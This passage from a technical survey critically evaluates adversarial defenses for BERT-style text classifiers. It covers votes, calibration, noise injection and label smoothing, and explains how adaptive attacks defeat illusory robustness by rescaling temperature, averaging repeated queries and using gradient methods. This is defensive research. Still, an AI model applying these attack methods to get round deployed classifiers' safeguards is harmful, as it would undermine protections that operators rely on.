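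Li and colleagues write that FreeLB++ beats the other defenses on IMDB "by a large margin under all attackers". Its lead over SAFER is 5.8 points under TextFooler, 2.9 under TextBugger and 1.4 under BERT-Attack. The standard error of a score p from n texts is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For a score near 45% on 1,000 texts, the standard error is about 1.6 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, or somewhat less if both models were tested on the same texts. A lead should be at least twice that, or 4.4 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only the lead under TextFooler is that large.

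Even that lead may be less certain than it looks. All nine IMDB attack scores for DNE, SAFER and RanMASK end in .0 or .5. A score measured on 1,000 texts has a one-in-five chance of ending that way, so all nine would do so about once in two million times. This suggests that Li and colleagues tested these three defenses on only 200 reviews, perhaps because each query required 16 runs of the model. SAFER's scores would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points, and none of FreeLB++'s leads over SAFER on IMDB would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

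RanMASK's scores and success rates on IMDB together imply that it correctly classified about 86.5% of the attacked reviews before the attack, well below its reported clean accuracy of 92.3%. The sample may have been unusually hard, or the clean accuracy may come from a different configuration.

These calculations account only for variation from the choice of test texts. Retraining the same model from a different random start can also change its robustness, as Morris and colleagues saw with augmentation. The 2021 comparison gives one score for each defense and attack and doesn't report how much it would vary between training runs.

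FreeLB++ also had the advantage of more tuning. Li and colleagues took most of the other defenses' settings from the original papers, but they designed FreeLB++ themselves and studied how its number of ascent steps affected accuracy under the same three attacks. They say they tuned settings on separate development texts, so they may not have tuned FreeLB++ on the test itself. But similar tuning would have helped its competitors. In their own sweeps on AG News, a larger norm limit alone raised both PGD and FreeLB above 40% accuracy under TextFooler. The main table therefore compares a well-tuned FreeLB++ with versions of PGD and FreeLB that Li and colleagues knew how to improve. TA-VAT and InfoBERT might also have improved with similar tuning.

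Members of the team had also helped to write the papers on RanMASK, DNE and TA-VAT. DNE did poorly, so favouritism towards their own work does not obviously explain the rest of the ranking.

The limit on changed words may exaggerate the benefit of embedding-space training. Li and colleagues set it at the point where attacks on undefended BERT stopped getting stronger, but attacks on a defended model may need more changes. In Li and Qiu's earlier test of TA-VAT on IMDB, which had no such limit, TextFooler changed 17.3% of the words on average, and the defense raised accuracy by only about two points. In the 2021 comparison, which stopped the attack at 10% of the words, TA-VAT raised accuracy from 10.3% to 28.2%. The two tests used different models, but a larger gain would be expected if the limit stopped many attacks that would have succeeded with more changes. FreeLB++ may have benefited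 from the limit too.

Two datasets are also a narrow basis for a general ranking, and Wang and Lin later extended the benchmark to other tasks. Adding tasks does not show how well each defense withstands an attacker who knows about it. All three attacks in the 2021 comparison were greedy and score-based, and Li and colleagues ran them the same way against every defense. They did not repeat queries to average out the randomness in SAFER and RanMASK, or use a decision-based attack to check whether FreeLB++ had only made the model's scores harder for an attacker to use.

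## Gains that disappear when the attacker adapts

A defense can raise accuracy under attack by causing the attack to miss adversarial texts that still exist. This robustness is illusory, because an attacker who searches differently can still find those texts. The scores in the 2021 comparison can't show how much of each defense's gain was of this kind.

A greedy attack uses small changes in the model's scores to choose its word substitutions. A defense can hide these changes by reporting votes, by making the model so confident that its scores hardly change, or by adding random noise.

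### Majority votes

SAFER and RanMASK can combine their predictions on altered copies of a text by averaging the logits or by majority vote. With majority vote, each class's probability is its share of the votes. Li and colleagues averaged logits in their main comparison but tested both rules on AG News. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Defense | Clean | TextFooler, averaged logits | TextFooler, majority vote |
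|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 94.5 | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 91.7 | 37.9 | 47.9 |

With 5% of the words hidden, or about two per article, RanMASK barely improved on undefended BERT's 19.1% when it averaged logits. When it counted votes instead, it scored 17 points above FreeLB++, the winner of the main comparison.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model classifies 100 copies of a text that has two possible labels, and the correct label's lead, measured in logits, follows a bell curve across the copies. The table shows the expected number of votes for the correct label as an attacker reduces its average lead, both when the lead varies little between copies (a standard deviation of 1) and when it varies a lot (4).

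| Average lead in logits | Votes, similar copies | Votes, varied copies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0 | 84.1 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 77.3 |
| 2 | 97.7 | 69.1 |
| 1 | 84.1 | 59.9 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Suppose one good replacement lowers the lead from 4 to 3. With averaged logits and similar copies, the attacker notices at once, because an average over 100 such copies varies by only about 0.1 between queries. With votes, the attacker will usually see 100 out of 100 both before and after, so this replacement looks useless, as do all the others. As Li and colleagues explain, a score-based attack leaves a word unchanged if none of its synonyms lowers the score. So it may never make the first of the four swaps that would together produce a tie.

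Li and colleagues call such vote shares close to "one-hot", meaning that one class gets nearly every vote. They expect this when the copies differ only slightly from the original, as in SAFER and in RanMASK with 5% of the words hidden. Hiding 90% of the words makes the copies differ much more, so the votes are more divided and even a small loss of confidence can change the count. That would explain why voting added only 10 points at 90%.

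Voting does improve robustness against an attacker who sees only vote shares and uses an ordinary greedy search. The certificates for SAFER and RanMASK also apply only to voting, because one altered copy can change the count by only one vote but can move an average of logits by any amount. The versions in the main 2021 comparison averaged logits, so they had no guarantee.

But nobody in that comparison tried a good decision-based attack on the votes. Such an attack doesn't use the scores, so one-hot votes don't hinder it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that comparing voting defenses with others may be unfair because the literature lacks effective attacks on voting, and they advise researchers to report results with averaged logits.

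Those results roughly show what an attacker with a copy of the model could do, since that attacker can create the altered copies and average their logits privately. The match isn't exact, because a text that changes the prediction under averaging may not change it under voting. An easy check would be to submit the adversarial texts found with averaged logits to the voting version of the same model, but Li and colleagues do not report doing this.

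Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, including a comparable one for images that combined many two-way classifiers by majority vote. Its inventors had reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by half its full range, which is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the defense made its gradients unreliable. They removed the operations responsible, and accuracy fell to 5% under changes one-sixteenth as large.

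Later text defenses have continued to use voting. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) introduces RSMI, which adds random noise to BERT's hidden layers, masks the words with the largest gradients and takes a vote over repeated runs. If the vote is not decisive, RSMI takes another with a more varied choice of masked words. On IMDB, RSMI scored 56.4% under TextFooler, compared with 23.8% for SAFER and 5.9% for undefended BERT.

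These results come from TextFooler, PWWS and BAE, which all use the classifier's output scores to guide their search. Moon and colleagues base the repeated vote on the assumption that an attacker will struggle to find the best direction of change in a randomized network. An attack designed for randomized models could make that search easier, so RSMI needs to be tested against one. The paper also leaves out FreeLB++, citing a reproducibility problem reported on GitHub.

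### Extreme confidence

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Vyas Raina, Samson Tan and colleagues made a model look three times as robust by changing only the temperature T, which divides the logits before softmax turns them into probabilities. A low temperature makes the model far more confident but never changes the predicted label, because the largest logit stays the largest.

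With two classes, if the leading logit is ahead by a gap d, its class has the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

Suppose a replacement reduces the gap from 4 to 3.

| Temperature | Probability at a gap of 4 | Probability at a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.953 |
| 0.05 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻³⁵ | 1 − 9 × 10⁻²⁷ |

At a temperature of 1, the attacker sees the probability fall by 0.029 and keeps the replacement. At 0.05, both probabilities round to exactly 1 in the number format neural networks commonly use. The attacker sees no change until the gap falls below about 0.9, although the replacement does the same damage at either temperature. A very high temperature has a similar effect because it pushes both probabilities towards one half.

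Raina and colleagues checked that overconfidence disrupts the attack's ranking of words. They compared the rankings for an ordinary model and an overconfident copy of it, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, so the attacks were often changing the wrong words.

A model can also become this overconfident by accident. Training software often shortens the gradient for the model's parameters when it is too long. Gradient normalization instead rescales every parameter gradient to the same length, including very short ones. With it, the average confidence of an ordinarily trained model on clean text rose from 97.1% to 99.96%. This is probably because gradients normally shrink as a model learns its training data, while normalization keeps the updates large, so the logits keep growing.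 PGD also normalizes a gradient when it shifts the embeddings, but that separate step does not cause this problem.

### How the attacker restores the scores

An attacker who receives the logits can divide them by a different temperature. The simplest way to choose one is to calibrate the model, which means making its confidence match its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The attacker collects some ordinary texts x_i with known labels c_i and finds the temperature that gives those labels the highest probability overall:

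T_a = argmin_T Σ_i −log P(c_i | x_i; T)

The attacker then runs the attack on the rescaled scores and submits the resulting texts to the original model. Because rescaling never changes the predicted label, any text that fools the rescaled model also fools the original. In the example above, the defender's temperature of 0.05 turns gaps of 4 and 3 into 80 and 60, and an attacker's temperature of 20 turns them back into 4 and 3.

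Raina and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the logits, but precise probabilities would often be enough, because the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities equals the difference between their scaled logits. If a service rounds its probabilities, the attacker can't recover these differences precisely and needs a label-only attack.

Raina and colleagues also searched directly for the temperature at which an attack succeeds most often on a set of validation texts. This takes many more queries than calibration, and a service might notice so many similar texts, while calibration needs only ordinary ones. The search mattered mainly for underconfident models. One such model scored 21.0% under TextFooler as served, 21.9% after calibration and 17.8% after the search, and the undefended model also scored 17.8%.

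The table shows their results for DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, on the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. All figures are percentage accuracy under attack. DDi-AT is a form of adversarial training that combines the gradients from several perturbed versions of each text.

| Model | TextFooler, as served | TextFooler, calibrated | PWWS, as served | PWWS, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 17.8 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 20.5 |
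| Made overconfident by temperature | 54.4 | 17.8 | 59.3 | 20.5 |
| Gradient normalization only | 47.2 | 18.8 | 53.0 | 21.4 |
| DDi-AT | 56.5 | 18.4 | 61.1 | 23.1 |
| PGD with gradient normalization | 58.0 | 17.7 | 64.5 | 25.2 |
| Ordinary PGD | 19.9 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Ordinary FreeLB | 19.5 | 19.5 | 24.6 | 24.4 |
| Ordinary ASCC | 15.1 | 15.1 | 23.5 | 23.5 |

The overconfident model in the second row is the undefended model with a different temperature, so none of its apparent gain was real. PGD with gradient normalization appeared to gain 40 points under TextFooler, but the whole gain disappeared after calibration. It kept a gain of about five points under PWWS.

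The paper reports a similar drop for ASCC with gradient normalization, from 54.3% to 15.1% under TextFooler. But the calibrated figures for this model are identical to those for ordinary ASCC under all four attacks, including the margins of error. Separately trained models would be very unlikely to match this exactly, so one set of figures may have replaced the other. The PGD figures do not have this problem.

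Calibration can reverse a ranking of defenses. Raina and colleagues trained five versions of DDi-AT with different numbers of perturbed texts and ascent steps. Under PWWS, the version with the highest accuracy before calibration fell from 61.1% to 23.1%, the lowest of the five, so a developer who tuned this defense with an ordinary attack would have chosen the least robust version. Another version fell from 40.1% to 31.2%.

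Testing an overconfident model with texts that fooled a different model is a poor substitute for calibration. Raina and colleagues gave DDi-AT the texts that TextFooler had prepared against the undefended model, and DDi-AT classified 52.5% of them correctly. Calibrating DDi-AT lowered its accuracy to 18.4%.

### What ordinary adversarial training keeps

Calibration left the scores for ordinary PGD, FreeLB and ASCC almost unchanged, so their gains did not come from extreme confidence. But on Rotten Tomatoes, those gains were small even before calibration. Under TextFooler, PGD and FreeLB scored about two points above the undefended model, and ASCC scored nearly three points below it. All three did somewhat better under PWWS, where ASCC gained 3.1 points, FreeLB 4.1 and PGD 6.3.

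The gains were larger on AG News. Under TextFooler, the undefended model scored 31.6%, compared with 44.1% for FreeLB, 45.9% for PGD and 49.8% for ASCC. On a set of Twitter posts labeled by emotion, all three defenses scored slightly below the undefended model's 5.8%. Raina and colleagues report calibrated scores for these ordinary defenses only on Rotten Tomatoes, so the larger gains on AG News have not been checked this way.

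The FreeLB result also applies to one version of FreeLB++, because Raina and colleagues used TextDefender's default settings, which make "FreeLB" effectively FreeLB++ with five ascent steps. Calibration did not show this version's robustness to be illusory. They did not test the 30-step version that won the 2021 comparison on AG News.

### Random noise inside the model

Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, set out to confuse the attacker's search. Their defense, AdvFooler, adds fresh random noise inside the network every time it classifies a text:

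z_(l+1) = h_l(z_l + ε), where ε ~ N(0, νI)

Here h_l is one layer of the network, z_l is its input, and ν sets the amount of noise. AdvFooler needs no training and runs the model once per text. Hoang and colleagues choose the largest ν that lowers clean accuracy by no more than about one percentage point.

The noise makes a word's measured importance random. Without noise, the importance I is the difference between the correct class's logits for the full text and for the text without the word. If the noise is small and added at one layer, the measured value follows

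I_new ~ N( I, ν(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²) )

where a and b are the gradients of the correct class's logit with respect to that layer for the two texts. (The paper leaves out the squares, but the variance requires them.) The average is still I, so the noise hides the importance from an attacker who asks once but not from one who asks many times.

In the invented film review, removing "cast" lowered the probability by 0.07 and removing "plot" lowered it by 0.01. If the noise on each returned probability has a standard deviation of 0.06, an attacker who queries each version once will rank the two words in the wrong order 24% of the time. Averaging 25 queries for each version reduces this to about once in 5,000, but ranking the review's nine words then takes 225 queries instead of nine.

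Hoang and colleagues tested AdvFooler under the limits of the 2021 comparison. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler in per cent.

| Dataset and model | No defense | FreeLB | AdvFooler | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT | 36.8 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 63.2 |
| AG News, RoBERTa | 41.0 | 52.0 | 53.3 | – |
| IMDB, BERT | 11.9 | 28.9 | 49.1 | 50.3 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 11.4 | 29.8 | 63.7 | – |

On AG News, AdvFooler scored between 0.4 points below FreeLB and 2.8 points above it across three attacks and two models, differences that sampling error could easily explain. On IMDB, AdvFooler led by 17 to 37 points. These figures can't be compared with the 2021 ones, because undefended BERT scored 36.8% on AG News here and 19.1% in the 2021 results, even though the limits were nominally the same.

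### Averaging out the noise

Hoang and colleagues write in their limitations section that they did not consider an attacker who repeats queries, but they do test one in an appendix. This attacker uses expectation over transformation, a method from image research, to average the model's randomized output over repeated queries. Because repetition uses up the query budget, they ran the attack with the usual limit and again with ten times as many queries. The table shows BERT's accuracy in per cent.

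| Dataset and attack | No defense | AdvFooler, ordinary attack | AdvFooler, averaging, same budget | AdvFooler, averaging, ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextBugger | 35.2 | 50.1 | 72.2 | 40.5 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 36.8 | 50.1 | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| IMDB, TextBugger | 9.2 | 42.4 | 59.5 | 38.6 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 11.9 | 49.1 | 59.7 | 41.2 |

(For the ordinary TextFooler attack on IMDB, the appendix gives 40.7%, which is the main table's figure for BERT-Attack. The 49.1% shown here is the main table's figure for TextFooler.)

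With the usual budget, averaging helped the defender because the attack ran out of queries before it found an adversarial text. With ten times the budget, averaging removed about two-thirds of AdvFooler's gain on AG News but only a tenth to a fifth on IMDB. The appendix does not report how many times the attacker repeated each query, so even the larger budget may have been too small for long reviews.

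Hoang and colleagues conclude that averaging has limited practicality and effectiveness. This conclusion is reasonable when the attacker must go through a website that restricts queries, but less so when the attacker has a copy of the model.

The AdvFooler paper also reports results against Maheshwary and colleagues' label-only attack, apparently on AG News. Undefended BERT scored 58.3%, and AdvFooler scored between 78.8% and 85.7%, rising with the amount of noise. The researchers ran each supposedly adversarial text through the model five times and used the most common label, to avoid counting chance errors as successful attacks.

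The attacker took no such precaution during the search. When noise briefly produced the wrong label, the attack accepted it and restored more of the original words, often ending with a text that the model usually classified correctly. An adapted version would repeat its queries near the decision boundary and take the most common answer. The attack was also fairly weak, since undefended BERT did far better against it than against TextFooler.

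Calibrating the model would probably not help an attacker against AdvFooler, because its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) is already close to that of the undefended model. The error was 2.3% on AG News and 6.9% on IMDB, compared with 3.9% and 6.3% without the defense. An attacker has to average out the noise that AdvFooler adds, or avoid it.

### Attacks that use gradients

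An attacker with a copy of the model can compute gradients instead of querying it. Gradients are hard to apply to word swaps because they describe small, continuous changes, and a swap is discrete. HotFlip, an early gradient-based attack, uses the gradient to estimate how much each possible swap would raise the loss, then picks the swaps with the highest estimates.

Hoang and colleagues ran HotFlip against several defenses. They attacked AdvFooler twice, once with its noise on and once with it off, then submitted the texts from the second attack to the noisy model. For RanMASK, the table shows only the test in which the attack did not account for the defense. The figures are accuracy under attack, in per cent.

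| Defense | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 59.3 |
| InfoBERT | 43.3 | 50.3 |
| FreeLB | 51.1 | 62.3 |
| AdvFooler, attacked with noise | 60.8 | 84.4 |
| AdvFooler, attacked without noise | 48.3 | 77.3 |
| RanMASK, defense ignored during the attack | 85.3 | 84.1 |

FreeLB still gained 13 points on AG News, but only three on IMDB, against an attack that does not depend on the returned probabilities. Switching off AdvFooler's noise cut its gain on AG News from 23 points to 11. The attacker needed the model's parameters to do this, but no extra queries.

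RanMASK's high scores are less informative because they show only that texts prepared against the undefended model rarely fool the defended system, which classifies masked copies of each text. An attack adapted to RanMASK would average the gradients over many masked copies. HotFlip also seems weak on IMDB, where it left undefended BERT with 59.3% accuracy, compared with 11.9% under TextFooler.

Newer gradient-based attacks are stronger because they optimize all the substitutions together. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) introduced one, usually called GBDA. It gives each position in the text a probability distribution over tokens, adjusts these distributions by gradient descent and samples altered texts from them. Extra terms in the loss favour fluent text with a meaning similar to the original. The attacker can also try the sampled texts on a different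 model whose parameters are secret. *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) reports a gradient-based method with a higher success rate than GBDA on every task except MNLI, where the two were comparable.

Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, use separate variables for which positions to change and which replacement to use at each. A language model proposes the candidates. During the search, the variables can take any value between 0 and 1, and the attack treats them as probabilities from which it samples actual texts. It tries to reduce

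max( Z_y − max_(i≠y) Z_i, 0 )

where Z_y is the logit of the originally predicted class and the inner maximum is the highest logit of any other class. The expression reaches zero when another class catches up, and the attack can then concentrate on making the text more fluent. Because it uses logits, a low temperature would not flatten it as it flattens probabilities. Dividing every logit by 0.05 makes the gap 20 times larger but doesn't change which substitutions reduce it most.

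Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad with other attacks on SST-2, against both an ordinary BERT and one trained with TextFooler's adversarial texts. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, so lower is better for the defender.

| Attack | Ordinary BERT | BERT trained against TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.8 | 43.6 |
| BERT-Attack | 86.4 | 76.4 |
| BAE | 86.6 | 77.5 |
| GBDA | 85.7 | 79.7 |
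| TextGrad | 93.5 | 81.8 |

Training against TextFooler almost halved that attack's success rate but lowered the other attacks' rates by only 6 to 12 percentage points. The model had mostly learned to resist the kind of substitution it saw in training. Access to gradients is not the main reason for the difference, because BERT-Attack and BAE use only queries and also succeeded more than three-quarters of the time. An attacker who knows which attack the defender trained on can use a different one.

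Hou and colleagues argue that training in embedding space is also ineffective against attacks as strong as TextGrad. FreeLB's result against HotFlip suggests some resistance to gradient-based attacks, but HotFlip is a weaker attack than TextGrad.

### Defenses tested on ready-made texts

Some recent evaluations are less demanding than the 2021 comparison. *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) describes an "adaptive" attack on sentiment classifiers, which builds a dictionary of damaging substitutions and updates their scores after each success but does not adjust to a particular defense. It fooled BERT on 99.7% of IMDB reviews with an average of only 27.5 queries.

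Enhos and colleagues' own defense reverses substitutions found in its dictionary and takes a vote over the possible repairs. They tested it on texts that TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and TextBugger had generated against an undefended model. The attacks never queried the defended system, so they could not search for words missing from its dictionary. Such words might not be hard to find, since the defense reversed only 22.1% of the altered words. Enhos and colleagues chose not to test rival defenses against their new attack.

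Their results for FreeLB suggest how much easier ready-made texts are to handle. On TextFooler's texts from IMDB, FreeLB had an F1 score of 88.4%. In the 2021 comparison, where TextFooler searched for weaknesses in the FreeLB model itself, accuracy was 29.4%. F1 and accuracy are different measures, and the models also differed, but neither difference is likely to explain a gap of almost 60 points.

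The three score-based searches that Bouri and colleagues used in 2026 queried the defended model, but none was adapted to the defense.

### Gaps in the adaptive tests

The table lists the adapted or partly adapted tests for each family of defenses, and important ones that the studies discussed here did not run.

| Family | Tests so far | Missing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding-space training | Calibration of PGD and FreeLB; HotFlip against FreeLB and InfoBERT | Calibration of FreeLB++ with 30 steps; label-only attacks |
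| Synonym neighbourhoods | Separate synonym lists; calibration of ASCC | Repeated queries against DNE, which mixes synonyms at random |
| Randomized smoothing | Averaged logits in place of votes; HotFlip with RanMASK's defense ignored | Label-only attacks on the votes; gradients averaged over the copies |
| Noise inside the model | Repeated queries; HotFlip with the noise off; an unadapted label-only attack | Label-only attacks with repeated queries; gradients averaged over the noise |

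Certified defenses need a different adaptive test, in which the attacker chooses words outside the certified set. TextFooler's attack on SAFER happened to use such words. The label-only test matters most for texts without a certificate.

That test would take a lot of computation, which may be why it is missing. Suppose a label-only attack sends 5,000 queries per text and the defense classifies 100 copies for each query. The model would then run 500,000 times per text. Hoang and colleagues' undefended BERT classified the 25,000 IMDB test reviews in 75 seconds. At that speed, the attack would take about 25 minutes per text, or more than 17 days for the usual sample of 1,000.

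## The comparison repeated on more tasks and models

The 2021 comparison tested one model on two datasets. Wang and Lin published a broader benchmark that also included newer defenses at the computational linguistics conference COLING in January 2025. One of these defenses, high-temperature training, appeared far more robust than the rest.

The benchmark uses six datasets, including the film-review sets SST-2 and MR. The task in MRPC is to determine whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in SciTail it is to determine whether a sentence supports a scientific statement. SIQA and CSQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Wang and Lin used the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, along with BGE-M3, a newer embedding model with about five times as many parameters as BERT.

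They attacked every text in each test set, more than 1,000 per dataset, with TextFooler and TextBugger at TextAttack's default settings. The main difference for TextFooler from the 2021 comparison is that it could change any number of words. TextBugger was probably weaker than in 2021, when it had ten times its original number of candidates per word. Against undefended BERT on SST-2, TextBugger averaged 41 queries per text, compared with 90 for TextFooler.

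Wang and Lin included only defenses that need no synonym list, because a real defender can't know how an attacker will choose synonyms. This excluded DNE, ASCC and SAFER. They also left out RanMASK, which needs no list, and the 30-step FreeLB++ that performed best on AG News in the 2021 comparison. Their FreeLB used five ascent steps.

Wang and Lin excluded generative language models because the ones they tried were less accurate than BERT on clean text. Llama3-8B's best results were 90.1% on SST-2 and 78.5% on MRPC, compared with 91.5% and 84.4% for BERT. They argue that high accuracy under attack means little if a model's accuracy on clean text is low. But they tried only two small models from 2024, which they prompted without training them for the task. They also quote a score of 98% on SST-2 for ChatGPT-3.5 with five examples in the prompt, which is higher than any of the encoders scored.

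### Three ways to change the training objective

Label smoothing, Flooding-X and high-temperature training don't create any altered texts. They change how training rewards confidence, which adds very little computation.

Ordinary training gives the correct class a target probability of 1 and every other class 0. Standard label smoothing moves a share α of the target to all C classes equally:

target = (1 − α) · original target + α/C

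With two classes and α = 0.2, the targets are 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is lowest when the correct logit is 2.2 higher than the other, so widening the gap further raises the loss. Wang and Lin tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.5.

Adversarial label smoothing gives the whole share α to the class that raises the loss most, which is the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. With two classes, a correctly classified text has targets of 1 − α and α. Standard smoothing with α doubled gives the same targets, so on a two-class task the two methods differ mainly in how strongly they smooth the labels.

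Flooding-X stops the loss J from staying below a chosen level b by replacing it with

|J − b| + b

Suppose b is 0.1. A loss J of 0.3 is unchanged, and training lowers it as usual. A J of 0.04 becomes 0.16, which training can reduce only by letting J rise. Training therefore keeps J near 0.1 instead of pushing it towards zero.

High-temperature training, which Raina and colleagues introduced in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, divides the logits by a large temperature during training. Wang and Lin used a temperature of 10. At that temperature, a probability of 0.95 for the correct class requires a logit gap of 29.4 instead of 2.9.

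Raina and colleagues suggest that a wider gap makes it harder for an attack to change the predicted class. This is true only if the effect of a word swap doesn't grow by the same factor. If training only multiplied every logit by ten, the same swaps would still fool the model.

### The results

The table gives percentages for BERT on SST-2. The last column averages each defense's gain under TextFooler, in percentage points, over all four models and the four datasets that aren't multiple-choice.

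| Defense | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | Average gain, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 6.6 | 28.1 | – |
| PGD | 92.6 | 8.7 | 34.3 | 1.4 |
| FreeLB, 5 steps | 92.0 | 8.6 | 31.8 | 1.7 |
| TA-VAT | 92.6 | 10.7 | 34.3 | 3.0 |
| Flooding-X | 89.8 | 11.6 | 30.4 | 0.7 |
| Label smoothing | 91.8 | 12.3 | 39.2 | 5.8 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.2 | 15.5 | 39.4 | 6.2 |
| High-temperature training | 91.7 | 41.6 | 50.9 | 31.2 |

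Embedding-space training did much worse than in 2021, when FreeLB gained 12.5 points under TextFooler on AG News and 19.1 on IMDB. Here it scored below the undefended model in five of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The new tests used much shorter texts, so they don't isolate the effect of removing the limit on changed words. But the results are consistent with the suspicion that this limit had made embedding-space training look more effective than it was.

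The order of the weaker defenses is uncertain. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which shares its first and last authors with the benchmark, retested several of the same defenses with BERT on SST-2. Undefended accuracy under TextFooler was almost the same, at 6.3%, but PGD rose from 8.7% to 12.6% and Flooding-X fell from 11.6% to 4.1%. Sampling error on 1,821 texts is only about 0.7 points for scores near 10%, so most of the change probably comes from retraining the models or from different settings. The averages over 16 combinations are a better guide, and both kinds of label smoothing score higher on them than embedding-space training.

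The gains from label smoothing are also unlikely to come from extreme confidence hiding information from the attacker. With a target probability of 0.9, a swap that narrows the logit gap from 2.2 to 1.2 lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.77, which an attacker can easily see. Very strong smoothing could still hide information by making the model underconfident, but Wang and Lin did not test for this.

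The multiple-choice results are weak evidence about any of the defenses. Undefended RoBERTa kept 58.0% accuracy on SIQA and 48.2% on CSQA, but TextFooler averaged only 16 and 12 queries per question, so its search space was very small. In the later study, TextFooler used 42 and 26 queries and reduced undefended BERT's accuracy to 3.7% and 3.3%. According to both papers, the experiments followed the same earlier procedure. The difference in models seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the attacks may have been allowed to change different parts of the questions.

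### Calibrating the winner

The measured robustness of high-temperature training is hard to trust because the model can become extremely confident if it returns to a temperature of 1 after training. At that temperature, a logit gap of 29.4 gives the correct class a probability that differs from 1 by less than one part in a trillion. The same extreme confidence created an illusion of robustness in Raina and colleagues' other experiments.

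Wang and Lin cite those experiments and write that high-temperature training counteracts the illusion by softening predictions. The high temperature does soften predictions during training, but a model that compensates with larger logits becomes more confident once the temperature is removed. The paper and its appendices do not describe calibrating the models before attacking them.

Raina and colleagues did calibrate their models first. They tested the same training temperature on the same film reviews, which they call Rotten Tomatoes instead of MR. The table shows percentage accuracy under TextFooler.

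| Model | Wang and Lin, ordinary | Wang and Lin, temperature 10 | Raina, ordinary | Raina, temperature 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.9 | 35.3 | 21.0 | 25.9 |
| RoBERTa | 6.8 | 42.4 | 17.0 | 22.0 |
| DeBERTa | 9.9 | 47.8 | 18.8 | 23.2 |

The apparent gain was 31 to 38 points in the benchmark, compared with four to five after calibration. This comparison is only suggestive, because the ordinary models also scored very differently in the two papers. Raina and colleagues used gradient normalization for all the models in this test, but that doesn't explain the difference, because their DeBERTa scored 17.8% without normalization or calibration, well above Wang and Lin's 9.9%.

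Raina and colleagues give stronger evidence in an appendix. They trained DeBERTa at a temperature of 200, attacked it on Rotten Tomatoes before and after calibration, and measured its accuracy each time.

| Attack | Ordinary training, calibrated | Temperature 200, as served | Temperature 200, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 32.4 | 38.9 | 35.8 |
| TextFooler | 18.8 | 56.6 | 26.8 |
| PWWS | 21.4 | 61.0 | 31.5 |
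| DeepWordBug | 21.1 | 67.2 | 35.2 |

For every attack except BAE, skipping calibration roughly doubled the measured accuracy. Only about a fifth of the gain under TextFooler remained after calibration.

The query counts in the 2025 benchmark also suggest that the attacks were searching without useful feedback from the model's scores. With RoBERTa on SST-2, TextBugger left adversarial label smoothing with 52.5% accuracy after an average of 49 queries, and high-temperature training with 56.8% after 102. When changing words lowers the score, an attack keeps changing them and soon has few candidates left that satisfy the similarity threshold. If the score doesn't move, the attack leaves the words unchanged and tests candidates until it has tried the whole text. This would explain why the number of queries doubled while accuracy differed by only 4.3 points, although other explanations are possible.

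The smaller gain that remained after calibration seems real, but it depends on the dataset. On AG News, raising the training temperature from 1 to 20 lowered DeBERTa's calibrated accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. When Raina and colleagues used only 10,000 of the training texts, a temperature of 20 raised accuracy from 32.3% to 38.3%. They could not explain why the effect reversed. On Rotten Tomatoes, adding a temperature of 200 to other defenses also helped, raising calibrated accuracy from 19.5% to 25.2% for FreeLB and from 15.1% to 27.4% for ASCC.

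Wang and Lin's own variant, TTSO++, scored slightly higher than high-temperature training in all 24 tests with BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on the four datasets that aren't multiple-choice. On SST-2, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 41.6% to 43.3%. It adjusts the temperature for each text according to the entropy H of the predicted probabilities:

T = 10 + 0.5 · H(p)

With two classes, H is at most 0.69, so the temperature never exceeds 10.35. Such a small adjustment seems unlikely to produce a consistent improvement. Wang and Lin's explanation doesn't resolve this, because they write in one passage that uncertain texts get a lower temperature and in another that they get a higher one, which is what the formula gives. Without calibration, we also can't tell from the tests whether the extra accuracy is real.

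### PuRe: removing the dominant direction

The later study by Wang and colleagues introduced PuRe, short for "purified representation". This defense changes the model's internal vectors instead of its training objective. It takes the table X of token vectors from the network's last layer and finds the direction v₁ in which those vectors are jointly longest. It then removes that direction from every vector:

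X ← X − (X v₁) v₁ᵀ

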